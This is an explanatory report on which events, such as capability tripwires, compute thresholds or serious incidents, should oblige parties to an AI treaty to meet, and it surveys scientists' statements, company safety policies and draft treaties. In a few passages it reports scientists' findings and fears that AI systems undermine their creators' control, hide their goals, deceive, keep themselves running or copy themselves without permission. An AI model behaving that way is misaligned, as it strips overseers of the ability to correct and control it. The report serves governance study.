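# Which events should oblige the parties to an AI treaty to meet

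## What a convening trigger is and why an AI treaty might need one

A treaty is a binding agreement between states that consent to it, called its parties. When a treaty needs continuing attention, the parties usually set up a body, often called a "conference of the parties", where they all meet on a schedule. Delegations review how the treaty is working and negotiate changes to it, on dates known months in advance. Talks on autonomous weapons also follow a schedule. For example, the government experts who discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met for five days in March 2025 and five more in September (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Scheduled meetings can also be postponed, as when the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, part of a separate series, moved from September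 2025 to February 2026.

An extraordinary session is a meeting of the parties outside the regular schedule. Treaties that allow for one tend to require that a certain number of parties request it or that the head of the treaty's secretariat call it. A convening trigger is instead an event, named in the treaty, that obliges the parties to meet when it occurs, even if no government would have chosen to raise the matter. For an agreement on advanced AI, the event might be a worrying test result, a very large training run, or an accident. No AI treaty is known to contain such a trigger, so the idea has to be judged on proposals and on experience from elsewhere.

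### To notify, to meet and to act

A treaty can impose three separate duties that discussions of AI agreements often treat as one. A duty to notify requires a party to tell the others about an event. A duty to meet requires the parties to send delegates who can discuss it, normally within a set time. A duty to act requires someone to change what they are doing, such as by stopping a training run or delaying a model's release. International rules on disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents begin with notification, and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is closer to a duty to notify than to a duty to meet.

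The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It contains all three duties, to exchange information, to consult and to act. Article 25 requires the parties to exchange "relevant and useful information" about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy, though only "as appropriate". Article 23 requires them to consult periodically. Articles 4 to 9 require each party to adopt or maintain measures that protect human rights, democratic processes and transparency, among other things. A government could comply with any one of these duties and neglect the other two.

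A convening trigger obliges the parties only to meet, which is less burdensome than having to act. Delegates give up some days, and a government may have to answer awkward questions. An obligation to halt a training run could set a company back months and lose a country its lead, so negotiators would fight over every word in the definition of the event. They can define the event more loosely if it only triggers a meeting, because an occasional unnecessary meeting is tolerable, unlike an occasional unnecessary halt to an industry.

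Emergency meetings have drawbacks, though. Investors and rivals who hear of one will conclude that something alarming has happened, and governments that have sat through several pointless sessions will start to send junior staff. A duty to meet also doesn't guarantee a result, since the parties can talk for two days and decide nothing. That freedom makes the duty acceptable to states that would refuse anything stronger, but it is also the main reason to doubt how much a convening trigger can achieve alone.

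### Which events could serve

Test results are one kind of possible trigger. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, here mainly whether it can do something dangerous. A tripwire is a finding that governments or companies have agreed beforehand will set off a particular response. For example, they might agree to respond if an evaluator finds that a new model can discover an unknown flaw in a common operating system and exploit it without expert help. A capability jump, a related idea, is a rise in measured ability that crosses a set level or clearly exceeds the earlier trend.

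Another family of triggers is based on how developers make a model rather than what it can do. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a compute threshold is an amount above which some rule applies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, puts the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative. If a treaty had set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, that training run would have obliged the parties to meet, whatever the finished model could do.

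The remaining candidates are things that go wrong. A serious incident is one in which an AI system contributes to grave harm, though each law that uses the term defines it differently. Most definitions would cover an incident in which an AI agent managing a power company's software cuts off electricity to a city's hospitals. A near-miss is an event that could have caused grave harm but did not, as when the same agent issues the command and an engineer blocks it. Loss of control means that a system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. It may result in a serious incident or a near-miss, depending on what the system does before they regain control.

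### How triggers differ

These events differ first in whether they come before or after harm. A pre-harm trigger takes effect before anyone has confirmed any harm. Test results, training runs and near-misses can serve as pre-harm triggers, but a serious incident cannot. Waiting for harm gives the parties firmer evidence but less time to use it. The UN's scientific panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, put this dilemma at the centre of its first report. As *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, policymakers need scientific evidence, but once the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

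A trigger can also be automatic or discretionary. An automatic trigger obliges the parties to meet once the event occurs, while a discretionary one requires a person or body to decide first that the event is grave enough. Discretion avoids meetings over faulty tests or trivial accidents, but somebody has to take responsibility for calling the meeting, and a small state may be reluctant to single out a large one. An automatic trigger removes that burden, but it works well only if the drafters foresaw which events would matter.

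When a trigger depends on a measurement, drafters must choose between a fixed level and a change from trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead with 161. If the parties had set a fixed level of 175 that month, 14 points higher, they could have expected to meet about a year later. Every later leading model would also have exceeded that level, so the parties would have had to raise it or keep meeting.

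Suppose instead that the parties had agreed to meet if the top score rose 7 points above its trend line, which is half a year's progress at 14 points a year. Steady growth would then never oblige them to meet, however capable the models became, and even a fairly sharp rise might not. Between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and its o1 that December, the top score rose by 6 points in 96 days, a little over 2 points more than the 3.7 implied by the trend. A treaty could include both a fixed level, for dangers that begin at a known degree of ability, and a trend rule, for unexpectedly fast progress.

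Finally, events differ in who can observe them. Bystanders notice a blackout, but a test result may be known only to the developer and the evaluators it invited, and a near-miss perhaps only to a few engineers on one shift. If only one party can see that an event has occurred, the duty to meet depends on that party's honesty. This makes it harder to get early warning, because the events that come well before harm are often the ones the fewest people outside a company can see.

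### New models every seven weeks, meetings every year

The usual argument for a convening trigger is that AI changes faster than diplomats meet. Release dates allow a rough check. On Epoch AI's index, 17 models in succession held the top place between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The first was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024 and the last was GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, so the top model changed 16 times in 784 days, or once every 49 days on average. Dividing the time between two meetings by 49 days gives roughly the number of times the top model would change between them.

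| Time between meetings | New leading models, one every 49 days | New leading models, one every 98 days | Rise in the index at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 7 | about 4 | 14 |
| 2 years | about 15 | about 7 | 28 |
| 5 years | about 37 | about 19 | 70 |

The main count is generous, so the 98-day column shows the count if every lead lasted 98 days, the longest any model has led since GPT-4. Epoch AI treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error, and several of the 17 are variants of one another and hardly separate generations. Even with 98-day leads, delegates who met every two years would have about seven new leaders to catch up on. The five-year figures extend the current pace, and nobody knows whether it will hold.

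The 14 points gained in a single year are roughly the distance between OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026. The UN panel, using a different measure, found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Tanner and colleagues. Over a year, that is a three- to eightfold increase. A yearly conference would have worked better in the recent past. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, so delegates who met on the anniversary of its release would have had one new leader to discuss.

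A treaty may still not need a trigger. Most changes at the frontier of AI are too small to call for a meeting, and if the only problem is speed, the parties could meet every quarter. A trigger works better than regular meetings when important events are rare and hard to schedule around.

The spring of 2026 offers an example. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Within hours the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in financial executives to warn them. The Bank of Canada summoned major lenders the next day, and officials in India and Japan held their own meetings later that month. In June Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public. The US government barred all foreign nationals from using it, then lifted the ban by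 the end of the month. The first global meeting on AI governance open to every UN member began on 6 July, 90 days after the announcement, but its date was unrelated to these events.

Alarmed officials met quickly without a treaty requiring them to, but each of those meetings was between a government and its own banks. Rival governments have less reason to trust one another with such a discussion, and more reason to wait for someone else to propose it. An obligation to meet is supposed to address both problems.

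### What exists in late 2026

There are many international talks on AI, but Bruun and colleagues write that many of those on peace and security "remained at the exploratory stage" in 2025, with governments still settling terminology. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Council of Europe's convention on AI are the two arrangements most relevant to convening governments.

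The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Dialogue. Because the resolution is not a treaty, the Dialogue has participants but no parties. It is a "platform to discuss" cooperation on non-military AI and is to meet once a year for up to two days alongside other UN events. Two co-chairs write a summary of each session. The resolution does not provide for additional sessions, either at a government's request or after an event. The scientific panel created by the same resolution can issue thematic briefs when it sees a need and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. It could therefore warn of a problem between sessions, but governments would not have to meet in response.

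Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, and the next will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. About six new leading models would appear in the 300 days between the sessions at the pace calculated above. The Dialogue has no later dates. Its present mandate covers only the New York session, and the Assembly has left open whether to continue it.

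The Council of Europe convention comes nearer to a trigger. Under Article 23, the organisation's Secretary General convenes the conference of the parties "whenever necessary", and must do so at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. This allows for an extraordinary session but does not tie it to any named event. A lawyer might argue that a grave AI incident would make a meeting "necessary", but the article contains no test of necessity. The Secretary General would have to decide, so the power is discretionary in the sense described above.

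The convention's scope narrows its use further. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This excludes most training runs and most tests before release. But the duty to exchange information still applies to risks that arise in research, so the parties are supposed to tell one another about dangers that the convention does not otherwise require them to address.

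These provisions do not bind anyone yet because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page lists 21 signatories and one ratification, on 15 May 2026, by the European Union, which is not a member state. If four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed.

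## Scientists' proposals for emergency preparedness and capability tripwires

In September 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Venice to discuss how governments should prepare for an AI emergency. It was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists that began near Oxford in October 2023. The Venice meeting produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which calls on governments to agree on tripwires, among other measures, before an emergency arrives.

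More than 30 people signed, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, but their signatures bind no government or company. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed, as did senior researchers at two developers, Anthropic in the United States and Zhipu AI in China.

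### Tripwires without a meeting

The signatories want each state to have an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its borders. These authorities would draw up a global contingency plan together. Under "emergency preparedness agreements", they would also "convene, collaborate on, and commit to implement" model registration and disclosure, incident reporting, tripwires, and contingency plans for severe cases. Registration and disclosure would let governments know which powerful systems exist and who is responsible for them.

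The statement describes "early-warning thresholds", which would work as tripwires, although it does not define a tripwire. An early-warning threshold is a level of ability at which a model may be close to doing something that nobody should allow. A developer would need to do only limited testing until its model passed that level, and would then have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it.

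The statement names no event that would oblige governments to meet, and it gives nobody the power to summon them. It uses "convene" to mean continuing cooperation between safety authorities. The closest it comes to a convener is a proposed international body that would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including tripwires. In time, the body could also set standards and back them with penalties, such as loss of access to markets.

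Under the Venice plan, when a model crosses a threshold, its developer and the developer's government must act, but other governments need not. A treaty drafter would have to add the duty to meet. The plan already provides most of what that duty would require: agreed thresholds, people to test models against them, and a body in regular contact with every national authority.

### The case for agreeing early

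In the same month, Holden Karnofsky explained the logic of such agreements in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. He called them "if-then commitments": if an AI model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), he argued that people can make such a commitment without first agreeing on whether the danger is imminent.

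There is a strong case for capability tripwires in a treaty between governments that see AI differently, because negotiators who could never agree on a forecast might agree on which test results should trigger a meeting. A government that doubts AI will ever help an amateur make a biological weapon can still promise to attend a meeting if a test shows that a model does. The promise commits it to little more than an occasional meeting over a false alarm if its doubts are correct, and it will want the meeting if they are not.

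Zhang and colleagues argue that fixing thresholds and responses beforehand avoids "the chaos of formulating responses during a crisis". They compare testing AI models to the China Earthquake Administration's monitoring of seismic activity to give early warning. The parties to a treaty could agree before an emergency who attends, who chairs and what information they share, and then use the meeting to discuss the danger.

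Some dangers may leave no time for such preparations. At the dialogues' July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the scientists concluded that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Experts who met in London that December worried that once a system can hide its goals or keep itself running, the chance to intervene could quickly disappear. If they are right, governments that wait for confirmed harm may act too late.

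Supporters also point to the Cold War. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, which began bringing together scientists from East and West in 1957 and influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty and several later agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The comparison suggests that scientists can help make agreements between rival governments possible, but that this may take years, since the test ban came in 1963, six years after the first conference.

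All these arguments support a duty to meet more easily than a duty to stop, for which governments would want far better evidence.

### From red lines to a search for thresholds

The Venice proposals grew out of a list of red lines, or limits that no AI system should cross, which the dialogues' participants had recommended in Beijing in March 2024. They wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The Venice meeting concentrated on how to enforce those limits, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

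A tripwire warns the parties that a red line, meaning something they have agreed must not happen, might be crossed. If the red line is a model copying itself across the internet without permission, a tripwire could be a model completing most of the necessary steps in a sealed laboratory. Parties that agree only on the red line will have no set reason to meet until someone has crossed it.

In Shanghai the scientists asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate standards. Two months later, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* brought the idea to a larger public. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the campaign during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The *Global Call* urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have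 signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but endorses none of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers want any treaty to include a list of prohibitions, a means of verifying compliance, and an independent body to oversee both. None of these would oblige the parties to meet when a model approaches a red line, though the independent body could call them together if they gave it that power.

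Experts met in London on 4 December 2025, at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, to try to turn the red lines into measurable thresholds. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records the discussion among 76 people from 16 countries, including staff of AI companies and national safety institutes. For loss of control, one recommendation was that specific rises in capability should automatically trigger stricter restrictions, though the report describes these triggers as "yet to be defined".

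Participants explained that it is difficult to set a limit because AI already helps to improve AI, and does so by degrees. No obvious point separates acceptable assistance from dangerous self-improvement, so any limit will look arbitrary and somebody will contest it. But many useful limits are arbitrary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, opens with the question of how many hot days make a heatwave. Weather services have to choose a number, and people can use it to prepare even though it is arbitrary. A clear but arbitrary level may also be good enough to trigger a duty to meet.

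The experts in London broadly agreed that governments should build red lines into procurement rules, financing arrangements and national laws step by step, instead of waiting for a universal agreement. Participants also thought that any universal red line on loss of control would require cooperation between the United States and China, which would be hard to secure. This is a significant concession from people who favour red lines, and it suggests that the first trigger obliging states to meet may appear in an agreement among a few of them.

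### The calls of 2026

The dialogues are not known to have issued a statement in 2026, but other groups have taken up their proposals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026), a shared research agenda that scientists updated in July, includes methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that governments should agree on international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

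The proposal closest to a shared tripwire is the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect released on 24 September. The three organisations asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system repeats the process. They objected that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and called for a common threshold that independent experts would verify. They also want governments to create the capacity for an international response to a crisis, including ways to shut systems down.

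That statement leaves governments to set the threshold and does not require them to meet when it is crossed. The campaign's original goal was a finished agreement, but three months before the deadline its organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations. That week, however, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed a call for AI to remain under human control.

In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both men, did not sign and has argued that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.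 If so, better-built test environments would solve much of the problem, and governments would have less reason to meet when a model becomes more capable.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the Global Call, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports the idea but argues that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind. He also expects any standard agreed today to need revision within a year or two. If he is right, the parties to a treaty would have to keep their thresholds somewhere easier to amend than the main text.

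### What companies promised and what they changed

Karnofsky set out the general form of if-then commitments a year after companies began making them. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, after working on it with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a policy sets out dangerous levels of ability, how the company will test for them, and which safeguards it will put in place at each level. Anthropic's thresholds cover help with weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

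At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report that twelve companies had published policies by December 2025. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not, including all three Chinese companies.

A treaty could require the parties to meet when they cannot clearly rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic acted on similar grounds in May 2025, when it introduced stronger security and stronger protection against misuse at the launch of Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant level of ability, but it could not clearly rule this out.

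In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to drop its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, in which one company gains little safety by stopping while its rivals continue. METR's policy director feared that without clear yes-or-no thresholds, risk could rise gradually with no single moment of alarm.

The revision strengthens the case for an agreement between governments, because rivals who stop together do not face the problem that Anthropic described. But it also makes company policies a poor foundation for such an agreement. If a treaty obliged the parties to meet whenever a model crossed its developer's own threshold, the developer could cancel the obligation by changing its policy. Drafters would do better to copy a suitable threshold into an annex that only the parties can change.

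Governments have started to make parts of these policies compulsory. California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since 1 January 2026, and a similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must define risk tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest one. Such estimates could help the parties to a treaty prepare for a meeting months in advance. Companies that don't sign the code must show by other means that they comply with EU law.

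### A cyber tripwire, step by step

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, an example of what a treaty would need to specify. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's rule that if a model reaches this level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A treaty could cover the same danger and also require governments to meet.

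The parties would begin by naming the ability. One of the campaign's examples is an AI system that attacks well-defended critical infrastructure, from the first intrusion to the final damage, with no human help. The parties would then need a simulated test, since nobody can let a model attack a real power station. For example, they could build 20 simulated networks, modelled on the control systems of power and water companies and defended to a published standard. An evaluator would give the model a target and count the networks on which it completes the attack.

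The parties would then have to choose the level that triggers a meeting. They might decide that success on 10 of the 20 networks corresponds to OpenAI's critical level. If they waited for that result, the dangerous model would already exist when they met, so they might set the tripwire at 4. These numbers are only illustrations, and whether any such test could be reliable enough to bind governments is a separate problem.

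The developer can run the test first, but it has an interest in a low score. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, and the survey's findings include a warning that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below the thresholds. A national safety institute could therefore repeat the test. Today such institutes depend on voluntary access, which politics can interrupt. Until 11 October 2026, according to Reuters, the US government was blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

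Once a model has been tested, the result has to reach the other parties to the treaty. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that need its stronger security measures. Google DeepMind has said it will share information with "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches one of its critical levels. Neither promise obliges a government to inform other governments, so the treaty would have to impose that duty.

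| Part of the tripwire | What a treaty might specify | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | A complete, unaided attack on well-defended infrastructure | Company thresholds and campaigners' examples |
| Test | 20 simulated networks | Tests that each developer chooses |
| Level | Success on 4 networks | Levels that each developer sets |
| Tester | The developer, then a national institute within 7 days | Voluntary access for institutes |
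| Notification | Developer to its government in 1 day; government to all parties within 2 days of the repeat test | Some company promises to inform governments |
| Meeting | Heads of national safety authorities, within 14 days of notification | No duty to meet |

On this timetable the parties would meet no more than 24 days after the developer's first result: 1 day to tell its government, 7 to repeat the test, 2 to notify the other parties and 14 to assemble. Between 2024 and 2026 a new leading model appeared every 49 days on average, so the model under discussion would still be current when the delegates met. They could consider warning infrastructure companies, asking for a delay to the model's release, or checking whether other developers were close to the same result.

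The hardest step is getting one government to notify the others. A state that learns that one of its companies has built a powerful cyber tool may prefer to keep the tool and the news to itself. Participants at the Athens Roundtable expected governments and companies to try to escape red lines by invoking national security and arguing that they must win a race against their rivals. A notification could disclose only that a model had crossed the level, and not how it succeeded, but rivals would still learn who was ahead.

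### Plans for the emergency itself

A meeting will achieve more if the attendees already have a plan. The most detailed proposal, by Zhang and colleagues, concerns China. An earlier version of their paper appeared in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. They define an AI catastrophe as one likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and fit their recommendations into the four phases that Chinese law already uses for disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics.

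In the first phase, prevention and preparedness, developers would adopt safety policies with thresholds and set up direct channels to the authorities. In the second, monitoring and early warning, developers and evaluators would test models regularly, and computing companies would watch for AI systems copying themselves without permission. In the third, response and rescue, a developer would restrict access to the dangerous model, and computing companies could cut off the hardware it needs to spread. The fourth, recovery and reconstruction, would include investigations that look for causes without assigning blame, followed by exercises based on past incidents and near-misses.

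Zhang and colleagues would make the first two phases compulsory by amending China's existing approval process. Providers of public generative AI services must already pass a security assessment covering 31 kinds of risk before release. Regulators would add tests for catastrophic risks and require each developer to keep a safety policy with several thresholds set beyond its current model's abilities.

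The plan is domestic and contains no duty to inform other countries. It matters for a treaty because it resembles what American and European developers already do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. If both countries' developers tested for similar abilities, negotiators could compare existing thresholds instead of inventing new ones. However, a Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

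International planning is less advanced. At a second closed session of the Athens Roundtable, 36 experts discussed how governments should prepare for serious incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports their view that many organisations have never tested their response plans. Their recommendations include emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds, a clear statement of who leads, and regular exercises. The same advice applies to an extraordinary session of the treaty's parties. If they never rehearse one, they could spend the first days of a real emergency working out whom to contact.

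Ministers and officials discussed international coordination on a panel at the AI summit in India in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, prioritised better testing tools and an update of the Singapore research agenda, while her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, wanted lasting institutions. Digital Watch reports that the panel agreed the next 12 to 24 months would be critical, because capabilities might outgrow existing methods of evaluation and control in that time. The updated Singapore agenda appeared in July 2026. An international centre with the staff and authority to respond to an AI emergency would take longer to set up, since governments would have to decide who pays for it and what it may order a company to do.

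### Dangers that are not on the list

A list of tripwires covers only the dangers that its drafters thought of. Zhang and colleagues concede a similar limit in company safety policies, which suit risks that people can anticipate and measure but may do less against the most novel ones. A list can also miss more ordinary dangers. In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread so quickly through Chinese companies and local governments that regulators restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. An agent like that could do serious damage without coming near a threshold for weapons or self-improvement.

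A list could even make matters worse. Governments might treat an uncrossed tripwire as proof that nothing is wrong, and a state that wanted to avoid an awkward meeting could point out that the event was not on the list.

Supporters reply that they never meant their lists to be complete. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes red lines for AI behaviour as "not intended to be exhaustive" and as a starting point for defining what is unacceptable. On this view, an omission leaves the parties no worse off than having no list, because they can still meet about other matters under the treaty's ordinary procedures. That holds only if the treaty makes clear that the list does not limit their other rights to meet.

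The Future Society replies that the list can grow, because incidents and near-misses show governments where they need new limits, including for harms that nobody had considered. This should work for dangers that first appear in a mild form, as OpenClaw's did, but it offers no protection against a danger that is catastrophic when it first appears.

Drafters can make a list of tripwires miss fewer dangers by choosing broad abilities over narrow scenarios. A test of whether a model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there would give warning regardless of the model's purpose or its user's. For dangers not on the list, a treaty could let a small number of parties demand an extraordinary session. Those parties would face the political consequences of calling the meeting, but only when the list had missed the danger.

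## The case for triggering a meeting on the size of a training run

A trigger based on training compute depends only on the size of a run, so it does not need a list of dangerous abilities. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt very large training runs. They prefer compute to capability tests as the main trigger because it does not require such a list.

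The size of a training run matters because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Researchers call the relationship between compute and capability a scaling law, but it describes past models and might not hold for future ones. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The imperfection matters less if exceeding the compute threshold only obliges the parties to meet.

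### How to count a training run

The simplest way to estimate the size of a training run is to multiply the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. For example, a run might use 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. That is about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip. Chips run below their top speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Together the chips perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so they reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

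Training compute can also be estimated from the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an internal value that training adjusts) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An inspector who knows both the hardware and the model can check this estimate against the one based on hardware.

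Neither method is exact. EU rules accept estimates within a 30% margin of error, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). With that margin, a run that its developer estimates at 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could have used slightly more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Treaty drafters could allow for this by requiring notification somewhat below the threshold that obliges the parties to meet.

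### Early notice and visible traces

The best argument for using compute as the trigger is that a developer knows roughly how much a run will take before it begins, because it has to reserve the chips and pay for the electricity, whereas an evaluator needs a model to test. If the developer gives notice when the 29-day run above starts, the notice periods from the cyber example (one day to tell the government, two to tell the other parties and 14 to assemble) would have delegates meeting on about day 17, with 12 days of training left. If it gives notice three weeks earlier, they can meet before training begins.

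Large runs are also hard to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that outsiders can detect a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent, from its size and power use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone could draw about 70 megawatts. Intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips too. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

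A new site also takes time to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). Other governments could use those months to ask what the site is for, but they would get no such warning of a training run at an existing site.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a precedent for basing an agreement on a number. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so the two governments did not have to argue over what counted as a large bomb. They still had to agree on how to measure explosions on each other's territory, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

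### What two draft treaties do at the line

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. The institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with some access to their inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that development paused.

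The proposal doesn't give a figure for the threshold. Scholefield and her co-authors reviewed other proposals and found figures from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so researchers who agree on the method can still disagree on the threshold by a factor of 10,000. One proposal, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, but these meetings would be scheduled, and no training run would bring one forward.

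The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to submit its code, data and compute estimate to an international technical body. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing before it started, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

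Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as a "best guess" that needs further study. They would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that. They deliberately set the ban's threshold below the amount of compute developers were already using in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

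An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern this agreement by consensus. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This provision comes closer than any other in either draft to triggering a meeting, because it gives two rival governments a month to take a position. However, they could do so without meeting, and the other parties would have no vote. The only meeting to which the draft guarantees all parties an invitation is a review conference every three years.

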